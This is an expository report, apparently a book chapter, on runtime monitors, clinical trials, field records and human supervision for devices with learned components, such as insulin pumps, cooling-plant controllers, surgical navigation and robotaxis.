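Suppose a user's glucose is 7 mmol/L and starts to fall by 0.1 per minute, so it will reach 4 in 30 minutes. The sensor lags behind the blood by perhaps 10 minutes, the next reading may be 5 minutes away, and a rule that requires two alarms adds another 5. In the remaining 10 minutes, stopping insulin will have little effect, and sugar may need 15 minutes to work. The user's glucose therefore still goes low, even though the monitor detects the fall. Acting on the first alarm would save 5 minutes, which cuts the total time from the start of the fall until the sugar works to 30 minutes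 and leaves no margin. The designer would have to trigger the alarm on a predicted fall or keep less active insulin in the body beforehand.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a similar trade-off for an unmanned aircraft steered along a runway by camera. In the simulated system, a monitor can switch between two networks that differ in how they handle poor images or dirt on the lens, or to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. To prevent rapid switching, one example rule requires poor image quality to last at least 10 seconds before the monitor changes networks. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would cover 50 metres in that time. This delay may be acceptable for a gradual loss of quality, but a sudden steering error would need a faster check.

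Many monitor experiments do not measure delay. Dario et al. and Vardal et al. both judged each image on its own, so their detection rates don't measure whether an alarm would come early enough during a landing or a drive. The share of hazards detected before the deadline would be a more useful measure.

### Monitors on small processors

The monitor shares a small chip with the component it checks, so limits on memory, time and energy can rule out some methods. Ranjbar and colleagues described a 1.4-megabyte neural network for cars. Estimating its uncertainty from five separately trained copies would take 7 megabytes and, if the copies ran one after another, about a millisecond. Running a single network 20 times with random parts switched off would need little extra memory but take almost 4 milliseconds.

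An insulin pump could easily spare that time. At 288 decisions a day, the 20 repetitions add up to about one second of computing daily, so they would also use little energy. A motor controller has much less time. Scholz and colleagues, at the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, allowed the motor's speed to deviate by more than 2 per cent for at most 10 milliseconds. Within that time, the controller has to detect a bad rotor estimate and correct its effect.

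They compared four detectors of unfamiliar inputs for the motor. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average, allowing for how the currents and voltages normally vary together. The diagonal distance is a version that needs less computation. Kernel density estimation and the histogram method estimate how common similar inputs were in training. The table shows roughly what percentage of samples each detector flagged under the strongest disturbance. Each flagged between 0 and 3 per cent of undisturbed inputs.

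| Disturbance | Desired behaviour | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Raise alarms | 20 | 5 | 50 | 65 |
| Random noise | Raise alarms | 90 | 42 | 95 | 100 |
| Time shift | Raise alarms | 78 | 5 | 75 | 65 |
| Wrong scale | Stay quiet, since the network copes | 60 | 18 | 78 | 83 |

No detector met the requirements for all of these disturbances. The diagonal distance raised the fewest needless alarms when the scale was wrong, but it missed almost every offset and time shift. When the researchers varied the load on the motor, the detectors' peak false-alarm rates ranged from 35 to 90 per cent of samples at loads that should not have triggered them. Even the 3 per cent rate on undisturbed inputs would be a problem, because a controller that made 1,000 estimates a second would get 30 false alarms a second.

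Scholz and colleagues describe the two distance methods as needing fewer computing resources and the other two as demanding, especially during training, but they report no measurements of memory, delay or energy. A rough calculation suggests how large the differences could be. For four inputs, the Mahalanobis distance needs 14 stored numbers (four averages and ten values for how the inputs vary together). Kernel density estimation with 10,000 stored examples needs 40,000 numbers, or 160 kilobytes at four bytes each, and compares every new input with all 10,000 examples. A histogram with 50 bars for each input needs only 200 numbers once it is finished, so most of the computing work is probably done on the workstation that builds it.

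The researchers conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be enough and recommend adding simple system-level plausibility checks. These checks usually require little computation. For instance, checking the estimated rotor position against the previous one takes a subtraction and a comparison.

### Whether a monitor can detect what nobody has seen

There is a mathematical limit to how far designers can rely on a monitor to handle situations missing from the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, analyses when software can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The paper calls the task learnable if some method approaches the best possible detector as the number of familiar examples grows, for any unfamiliar inputs within a stated range.

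If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method can in general learn the best detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Suppose 10 per cent of a pump's familiar inputs are rapid falls in glucose. If a new medicine also produces rapid falls, the best detector might flag them all. If the medicine instead produces an entirely different pattern, the best detector does not flag rapid falls. The training data are the same in both cases, so any method must treat rapid falls the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them, even with more training data of the same kind.

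Fang and colleagues prove that learning can also fail when the two kinds of input never overlap. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, the task is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital devices meet this condition in principle, but this helps little in practice. A sensor that reports whole numbers from 40 to 400 has 361 possible readings, and two hours of readings can form about 10⁶¹ sequences.

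According to the theory, detection is learnable in some restricted cases, such as images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect a monitor to notice that a landing camera is pointing at the inside of a hangar. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere and that different situations need different methods.

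The experiments have a related weakness, since researchers built or adjusted every monitor using data they already had. Vardal and colleagues trained theirs on haze and blur. Scholz and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each method and disturbance, although nobody can know in advance which disturbance a motor in use will face. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that inputs an attacker designs to deceive a network are likely to deceive general-purpose monitors too. A monitor trained on the same records as the predictor may well have the same gaps, so detection could be worst where the predictor is least reliable.

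Even without that problem, a monitor reduces risk by a limited amount. In the pump example, one decision in 10,000 is hazardous and the monitor misses 5 per cent of those. At 12 decisions an hour, the pump makes 6 × 10⁻⁵ undetected hazardous decisions per hour. If each one led to a dangerous failure, the failure rate would be 600 times the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the monitor caught only 50 per cent of hazardous decisions in an unfamiliar situation, the rate would be 6,000 times that boundary, even with no increase in hazardous decisions.

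Testers can get a more realistic estimate by keeping whole types of disturbance out of the monitor's development. They could train a monitor on haze and test it on blur, or develop a pump monitor without any records of fever and then test whether it detects one. A monitor that fails this test is unlikely to do better with a disturbance that nobody has thought of. Passing is better evidence than a high score on familiar disturbances because it shows that the monitor can detect at least one kind of problem it was not built for, but testers can only hold out disturbances they have thought of.

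## Trials and field records of devices that act on their own

Users expose a device to conditions that no tester thought of. Developers of insulin pumps move toward those conditions in stages, starting with simulated patients, then a few supervised volunteers, then volunteers at home, and finally everyone whose doctor prescribes the pump. Each stage is more realistic, but the developers have less control over what happens, and in routine use they may never hear about it.

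### Simulated patients

Pump developers mostly use the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor, a controller and a pump. In each cycle, the sensor model adds a measurement error to the patient's glucose level, the controller calculates an insulin dose, and the pump model delivers it. Equations then give the next glucose level by simulating how carbohydrate moves from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and how insulin moves from under the skin to where it acts.

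The simulator's original population has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, who differ in weight, daily insulin need and other characteristics. A simulated day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so one computer could run all 300 simulated patients for a year in about 61 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, but developers still have to test their pumps on people.

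The first version underestimated hypoglycaemia. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, its developers changed how it modelled insulin's action at low glucose in 2013 and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In both versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn, and a model of sensor error.

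A controller tested in 2009 could therefore have looked safe partly because the virtual patients had low blood sugar less often than real ones. Later versions of the simulator are better, but they include events such as a kinked tube or a patient sleeping on the sensor only if a programmer adds them to the test. The simulator is good for comparing controllers and rejecting bad ones, but *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people.

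### Networks that imitate a tested algorithm

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to control a pump by reproducing the doses chosen by an existing controller. The existing controller uses model predictive control. At each step, it predicts the effects of possible doses and solves for the best schedule. The researchers ran it for about 4.5 million simulated days, or 12,000 years, to produce the doses used for training.

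Most learned components have no written specification, but this network has something close to one in the dosing algorithm it was trained to copy. Testers can run that algorithm on any input, including one absent from the training data, and compare its dose with the network's. Agreement shows only that the network is a good copy, so any mistake in the original algorithm remains.

Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes tried both controllers in 20-hour sessions at a hotel. According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), their glucose was in range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. The pump maker Tandem and the sensor maker Dexcom supplied the equipment, and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the study.

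*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, reports that glucose was below 70 milligrams per decilitre for 1.88 per cent of the time with the network and 1.79 per cent with the original controller. Given the same inputs, the two controllers' insulin doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate each dose, compared with 8.3 for the original, which matters because a pump's processor is small.

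Kovatchev hopes that later versions will learn from the wearer's own data. Such a network would differ from the original algorithm by design, so testers could no longer treat every difference as an error.

### The AIDANET trial

AIDANET, a network from the same research programme, can dose insulin without the user announcing meals. It takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested it on six adults in daily life. Each spent seven days on AIDANET and seven on usual care, in random order. Usual care was a commercial closed-loop pump, a demanding comparison.

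During the AIDANET week, participants counted carbohydrates on one day and on another used "Easy Bolus", a simplified meal dose that required little input.

| | Usual care | AIDANET, all seven days | Carbohydrate-counting day | Easy Bolus day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 70.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 168 | 161 | – | – |

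Rodrigues and colleagues write that the results favoured AIDANET. Time in range and mean glucose did improve, but time with low glucose rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day. With only six participants, none of these changes is strong evidence of a real effect. The 3.1-point difference in time in range has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points because participants varied so widely. The researchers did no statistical tests and described the trial as a pilot. The figures for carbohydrate counting and Easy Bolus come from only six person-days each.

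The evidence on agreement is stronger because it draws on many doses. In a later analysis of recorded data, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If a unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, as in the earlier example, a difference of 0.0317 units changes glucose by only about 0.06 mmol/L.

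Small errors could still add up. If every dose for three hours were 0.0317 units too large, the user would receive 1.1 extra units, enough to lower her glucose by 2.3 mmol/L. This is a pessimistic case, because the controller would normally detect the fall and reduce later doses. The 99 per cent figure also does not limit the size of the error in the other 1 per cent of doses, about three a day at one dose per cycle. A maker would want to know the largest total difference over several hours as well as the typical difference per dose.

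Another trial adds a component trained by reinforcement learning to give an early meal dose. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and learns which ones lead to the best long-term result. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 16 participants and describes a comparison of AIDANET with and without the component. There is no original algorithm to compare a component trained this way with, so its safety depends more on the limits around it and on trial results.

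### Detecting a meal that nobody announced

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that users often misjudge or forget the meals they are meant to announce. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to recognise a meal from two hours of glucose and insulin data. All the training data came from 199 simulated patients.

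When the network considered a meal at least 86 per cent likely, an app recommended a dose. It subtracted 1 per cent for every minute since the presumed start of the meal, because insulin that arrives late may still be active after the meal has worn off. For a 30-gram meal detected after 25 minutes, someone who needs one unit for every 10 grams would get

0.75 × 30/10 = 2.25 units.

Fifteen adults enrolled and 13 completed the trial. The network detected 20 of 24 meals (83.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 95 per cent). Detection took 25.9 minutes on average, largely because glucose usually did not rise detectably until about 20 minutes after eating. One missed meal was high in fat, which slows the rise.

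Compared with a controller that had no meal detection, the system cut time with glucose above 180 milligrams per decilitre by 10.8 percentage points in the four hours after a meal. Time in range rose by 9.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Time with low glucose did not differ significantly either, although participants needed sugar twice with meal detection and never without it.

The network also raised four false alarms. One occurred after a participant ate sugar to treat low glucose, causing a sharp rise that the network classified as a meal. An automatic dose would have counteracted the treatment. The false alarm did not lead to dangerous hypoglycaemia in the trial. The researchers plan to switch off detection after a user reports eating sugar, but this will work only if the user reports it.

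Participants had to confirm every meal dose and could change it after discussion with the clinical team. They or an investigator changed the dose in 54.5 per cent of correctly detected meals, almost always to increase it. The trial therefore supports using the network for advice but gives little direct evidence about a pump that acts on the detections by itself.

The trial provides a useful check on the simulator, which had predicted 79 to 90 per cent detection and a delay of 27.5 minutes. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues consider this evidence that simulators can estimate performance before a clinical study. That is reasonable for ordinary meals of 45 to 66 grams, the range in this trial, but not for the high-fat meal or for the participant on a ketogenic diet whom the researchers withdrew because of high ketones during the comparison arm.

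### At home without anyone watching

In many early trials, staff monitor participants' glucose remotely and intervene if it gets too low. Pryor and colleagues included such monitoring. Haidar, Legault and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* that this monitoring can make a pump look safer than it is, because the result reflects both the pump and the staff.

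One trial tested a conventional closed-loop controller on 36 adults at home for 12 days, without remote monitoring, and compared it with 12 days on an ordinary pump and glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 61 to 69 per cent, and time with low glucose fell from 3.5 to 1.6 per cent. The controller was active for 90.2 per cent of the time. If it lost contact with the pump for more than 20 minutes or with the sensor for more than 30, the system returned to the user's usual background rate. The results include those periods, so they describe the whole device, including its fallback.

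Even this trial was less demanding than routine use. It excluded pregnant women and anyone with a recent severe hypoglycaemic episode, required participants to stay within two hours of Montreal, and used a controller that the researchers had made more cautious for its first unsupervised test.

A trial can also deliberately include a known hazard. In one that Rodrigues and colleagues review, adults with type 1 diabetes exercised while using one of two pumps that responded to exercise. During the 12-hour clinic session, glucose was low for 1.3 per cent of the time with one pump and 2.5 per cent with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both pumps had a neural network that could suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose, so the trial could not show whether this learned safety function helped.

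The evidence for automated insulin delivery in general is much stronger. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which time in range rose by 11.7 per cent. But this evidence does not automatically apply to a learned controller, which may make different mistakes.

### Rare harms that small trials miss

Severe hypoglycaemia, in which a person needs someone else's help, is uncommon with modern pumps. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a rate of 1.82 episodes per 100 patient-years with automated delivery. The table lists the number of episodes expected in each trial at that rate. None of the trials had any, and the last column gives the highest rate compatible with that result under the rule of three.

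| Trial | Patient-years on the tested controller | Expected severe episodes | Highest compatible rate per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel trial of the imitating network | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 8,800 |
| AIDANET | 0.11 | 0.002 | 2,600 |
| Haidar and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.02 | 250 |
| Six-month trial of a conventional controller | 56 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The AIDANET result is thus compatible with a rate about 1,400 times the usual one. At the usual rate, even a trial the size and length of *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues) would have no severe episodes about a third of the time. That trial had one case of ketoacidosis, in the closed-loop group, which is too few to compare the groups.

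A trial would need about 1,300 patient-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of severe hypoglycaemia. Small trials also cannot reveal a flaw that appears only with a particular sensor batch, or an attack on many pumps at once.

### Learned control of cooling plants

An office building can switch controllers every day, which makes a fair comparison easier than in medicine. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane took advantage of this in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used reinforcement learning to run two chiller plants, which cool the water that cools a building's air. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

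Every five minutes, the software chose settings in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Several neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements with limits, such as temperatures and flow rates.
3. It discarded any combination predicted to break one of those 24 limits, with a margin that grew when the networks disagreed.
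4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another to gather data.

Suppose water must stay below 7.2 °C. If the networks predict a maximum of 7.0 on average but differ by about 0.4, the software adds the two, gets 7.4 and rejects the settings.

The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. It could also switch back to the old rule-based controller, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the learned controller handed over control when it found no safe action. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 limits on settings but not the other 24, which the software enforced through learned predictions, so the protection was weaker than in the Simplex architecture. They accepted small violations, which is reasonable when an office gets slightly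 warm but would not be for a low-glucose limit.

The learned and rule-based controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based one at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. It broke the 24 limits about as often. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller before the test, so savings might be larger at an average plant.

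The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little left to optimise. The tests ran mainly between seasons, so they provide less evidence about the hottest days, when a cooling failure would matter most.

The controller also retrained every day on the latest data, and during the experiment engineers fixed software and relaxed limits, some of which had conflicted and left no permitted action. The 9 and 13 per cent figures therefore reflect both the software and the engineers' work on it, and another site without that work might do worse.

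Before the controller worked properly, engineers trained a network on records from the old rules, which had rarely varied some settings. The network learned to predict energy use while ignoring those settings, so its predictions were accurate but it could not choose between actions. Engineers found this by checking whether the network responded as expected, for example by predicting higher energy use if two chillers ran when one was enough. They then chose which models to deploy mainly by these checks rather than by average error. A glucose predictor trained on a cautious pump's records could have the same fault, because the records would contain few large doses.

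Companies have used related methods elsewhere. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists Google's data centres and cooling at the telecommunications company TELUS, where engineers first built a simulation of each building from its energy data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not treat the Google case as confirmed reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, some of them at Google, describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, which suggests that it was reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting unsafe actions after the network proposes them reduced overheating far more than penalising overheating during training. It also says that researchers too rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves.

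*LC-Opt* (2025), which provides simulated liquid-cooling plants, proposes moving to real plants cautiously, through simulation, a physical test rig, "shadow mode" and then gradual introduction. In shadow mode, the new controller receives live data and computes commands, but the old one still runs the plant. This is safe and shows how often the two controllers disagree, but not how the plant would have responded to the new commands, so the first days of real control still carry some risk.

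### Insulin pumps in routine use

Connected pumps give their makers far more data than any trial. In a 2021 study, Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev analysed a year of uploaded data from 9,451 users of Control-IQ, a Tandem pump with a conventional controller developed at the University of Virginia. Users' time in range rose from about 64 per cent to about 74 per cent after they started using it. The gain is close to that in the six-month trial, which is good evidence that the benefit extends to everyday use.

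The study compared users with themselves before they switched. It included only people with enough uploaded data, so it left out those who gave up the pump early, perhaps because it worked badly for them. Both researchers worked at the university that developed the controller.

A bigger limitation for safety is that glucose readings do not show whether someone lost consciousness or needed help. At 1.82 episodes per 100 patient-years, this group would have had about 170 severe episodes during the year, enough to estimate the rate well. To identify them, a maker would have to combine the pump data with hospital records or regular questions to users.

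### Adverse-event reports and recalls

The FDA collects reports of medical device malfunctions and injuries from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. In February 2026, Reuters examined these reports and found at least 1,401 between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The figures have no comparison group or count of how often doctors used the devices, so they do not give a failure rate.

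Reuters examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery, and both sued.

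Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events happened. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and the device or its AI.

Integra has a financial interest in that answer, but the reports cannot settle the question. They rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the rate per operation would not have changed if surgeons performed nine times as many operations with TruDi after 2021. News of a problem or a lawsuit can also prompt more reports. A navigation system can also show the wrong position for reasons unrelated to machine learning, for instance if staff align the scan poorly with the patient's head or a tracker moves.

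To attribute an injury to the AI, investigators would need the software version and the recorded positions from that operation, and would have to test whether the error disappears without the learned component. A large number of reports can't replace that work, and neither can a company's denial, but the increase in reports was a good reason to investigate.

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed an abnormal rhythm in only one. If so, counting the reports would overstate the misses sixteenfold. A count can also be too low, because doctors may never learn of some misses and so don't report them.

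Recalls are usually better documented, because a company or the FDA has decided that a product needs correction. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee and colleagues linked FDA records of 950 AI-enabled devices to recalls. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason for recall was a diagnostic or measurement error.

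Early recalls suggest that better testing before sale could have found some faults, and Lee and colleagues found that many recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. But a recall applies to a whole product, and the AI may be a small part of it, so a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because of its cables. The 6.3 per cent figure is also not an annual rate, because some devices had been on sale for many years and others for months. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had over 90 per cent of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may have more users who find faults.

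### Robotaxi crash rates

Crash rates are much easier to calculate for robotaxis, because companies know how many miles their cars have driven and US regulators require them to report crashes. In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison included crashes regardless of who was at fault.

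Waymo employees did the analysis, and the exact percentages depend partly on their adjustments. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, for example, so the researchers raised the human rate for less serious injuries. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, the correction multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. An 80 per cent reduction with the correction would still be about 71 per cent without it, so the direction of the result is fairly robust.

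A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, it counted two injury claims against Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims data don't depend on police records, which miss some crashes, and they reflect liability rather than mere involvement. The two studies agree despite using data with different weaknesses, which makes them more convincing together than either is alone, although Waymo took part in both.

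Neither study separates the effect of the learned software from that of other features of robotaxis, which are new, well maintained and full of sensors, and can get advice from remote staff. This hardly matters to a passenger, who uses the whole service, but it does matter to a maker who wants to put similar software in a cheaper car. It also matters to a company that expands to snowy cities, where its cars would meet conditions that make up little of the present record.

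The record is also too short to support many conclusions about deaths, since 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

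## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Trials and field records rarely separate a device's performance from that of the people around it. Participants in the meal-detection trial confirmed every dose, and robotaxis can get advice from remote staff. A manufacturer that relies on such a person as a safeguard needs evidence that the person will notice a failure and respond correctly in time. Psychologists were studying how well people do this long before devices contained learned components, mostly with pilots, plant operators and drivers.

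### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), writing about chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, argued against relying on a human supervisor. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when something unusual happens. She argued that automation removes what a person needs to do either job well.

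Taking over from automation requires skill, and unused skills fade. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored the automation for a year may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

It also requires knowing how the process behaves and what it is currently doing. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the plant, but a supervisor who has to act within a minute has no time to do this.

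People cannot keep watching attentively when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge relied on experiments by Norman Mackworth, whose participants watched a pointer for occasional double-length jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

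Her last premise is that if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to say which of those decisions are wrong. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Most of this applies to a closed-loop insulin pump. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would not have. A person who has injected insulin for 20 years can probably manage if her pump stops dosing automatically, but someone who started on a closed-loop pump soon after diagnosis may have had little practice. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tube slowly begins to leak, the pump increases its insulin output and glucose stays normal until the pump can no longer compensate.

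Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but she supported it mainly with examples and a few small studies. She did not give the size of any of these effects, and some might be too small to matter.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Driving provides the most data. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until a warning or a visible hazard required the driver to act. The take-over time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

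Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it possible to estimate what lengthens or shortens the response.

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or similar device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at another task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
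| Warning by sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The practice effect supports Bainbridge, although it shows only that people are faster on a second attempt in the same experiment, not that skill fades over months. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these times depend on how quickly drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. Designers should therefore not aim for a short average, and drivers who respond very fast may brake or swerve dangerously.

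The average is even less useful for judging safety, because accidents come from the slowest responses. Suppose individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 140 would then need more than 7 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 9. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in the average time and about 275 metres in the time that the slowest driver in 1,000 takes to respond. Real response times may have a longer tail. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages leave out drivers who never responded, and they decline to recommend any time as safe.

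### Drivers who watched and did not act

In most of those experiments with higher automation, a warning prompted the driver to take over. A supervisor of a less capable system may get no warning and have to recognise the failure herself. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this situation at Volvo Cars with 106 employees who did not work on automated driving.

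Each participant sat in a car that followed another car on a test track, usually at 70 kilometres per hour, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. The participant then had about three seconds to avoid it. The participant could also have glimpsed the obstacle in a curve, 14 seconds before reaching it.

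| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise, no reminders | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 |
| 3, first half | 30 | Half-hour training on the car's limits, reminders to watch the road | 7 |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same, plus reminders to hold the wheel | 9 |

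In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver took hold of the wheel and steered before the automatic braking started.

Reminders largely corrected the inattention. In the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and all five drivers who hit the bag were looking ahead in the last five seconds before it. But across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The 60 drivers in the third experiment had been told explicitly in training that the car would not detect objects on the road, but 16 of them still hit one. Most of those 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several had expected the car to brake or steer.

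This adds to Bainbridge's argument, which emphasises fading attention and skill. These drivers were looking at the obstacle and knew how to brake, but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle at 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime and after dark lighting conditions* is consistent with this. When the car was driving, its participants made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than when they drove themselves, but there was little sign that they had looked at the hazards later.

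The exact percentage is less certain than the general finding. With 76 drivers, the true rate could be from about 19 to 39 per cent. The participants knew they were in a test, two experimenters rode with them, and the obstacles were soft. Some drivers said hitting one would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so the study cannot show how many people would have hit a suddenly revealed bag without automation. The samples were also too small to show whether holding the wheel makes a difference.

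### Approving and correcting a machine's decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It makes oversight difficult even for a person in the loop, whose task seems easier because the device waits for her approval. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of students in a simulated emergency who followed a robot away from the fire exits.

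*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a study of people running a simulated plant, distinguishes three ways this bias can arise. An operator may not look up the information that would expose a wrong diagnosis, may look it up but explain away the contradiction, or may look at it without taking it in. A pump that displays its reasons for a dose would help mainly with the first problem.

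The amount of work the machine takes over also matters. A device may show a glucose trend, interpret it, recommend a dose or deliver the dose. Researchers consider a device more highly automated the further it goes along this sequence. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Victor and colleagues cite in support of their results, pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

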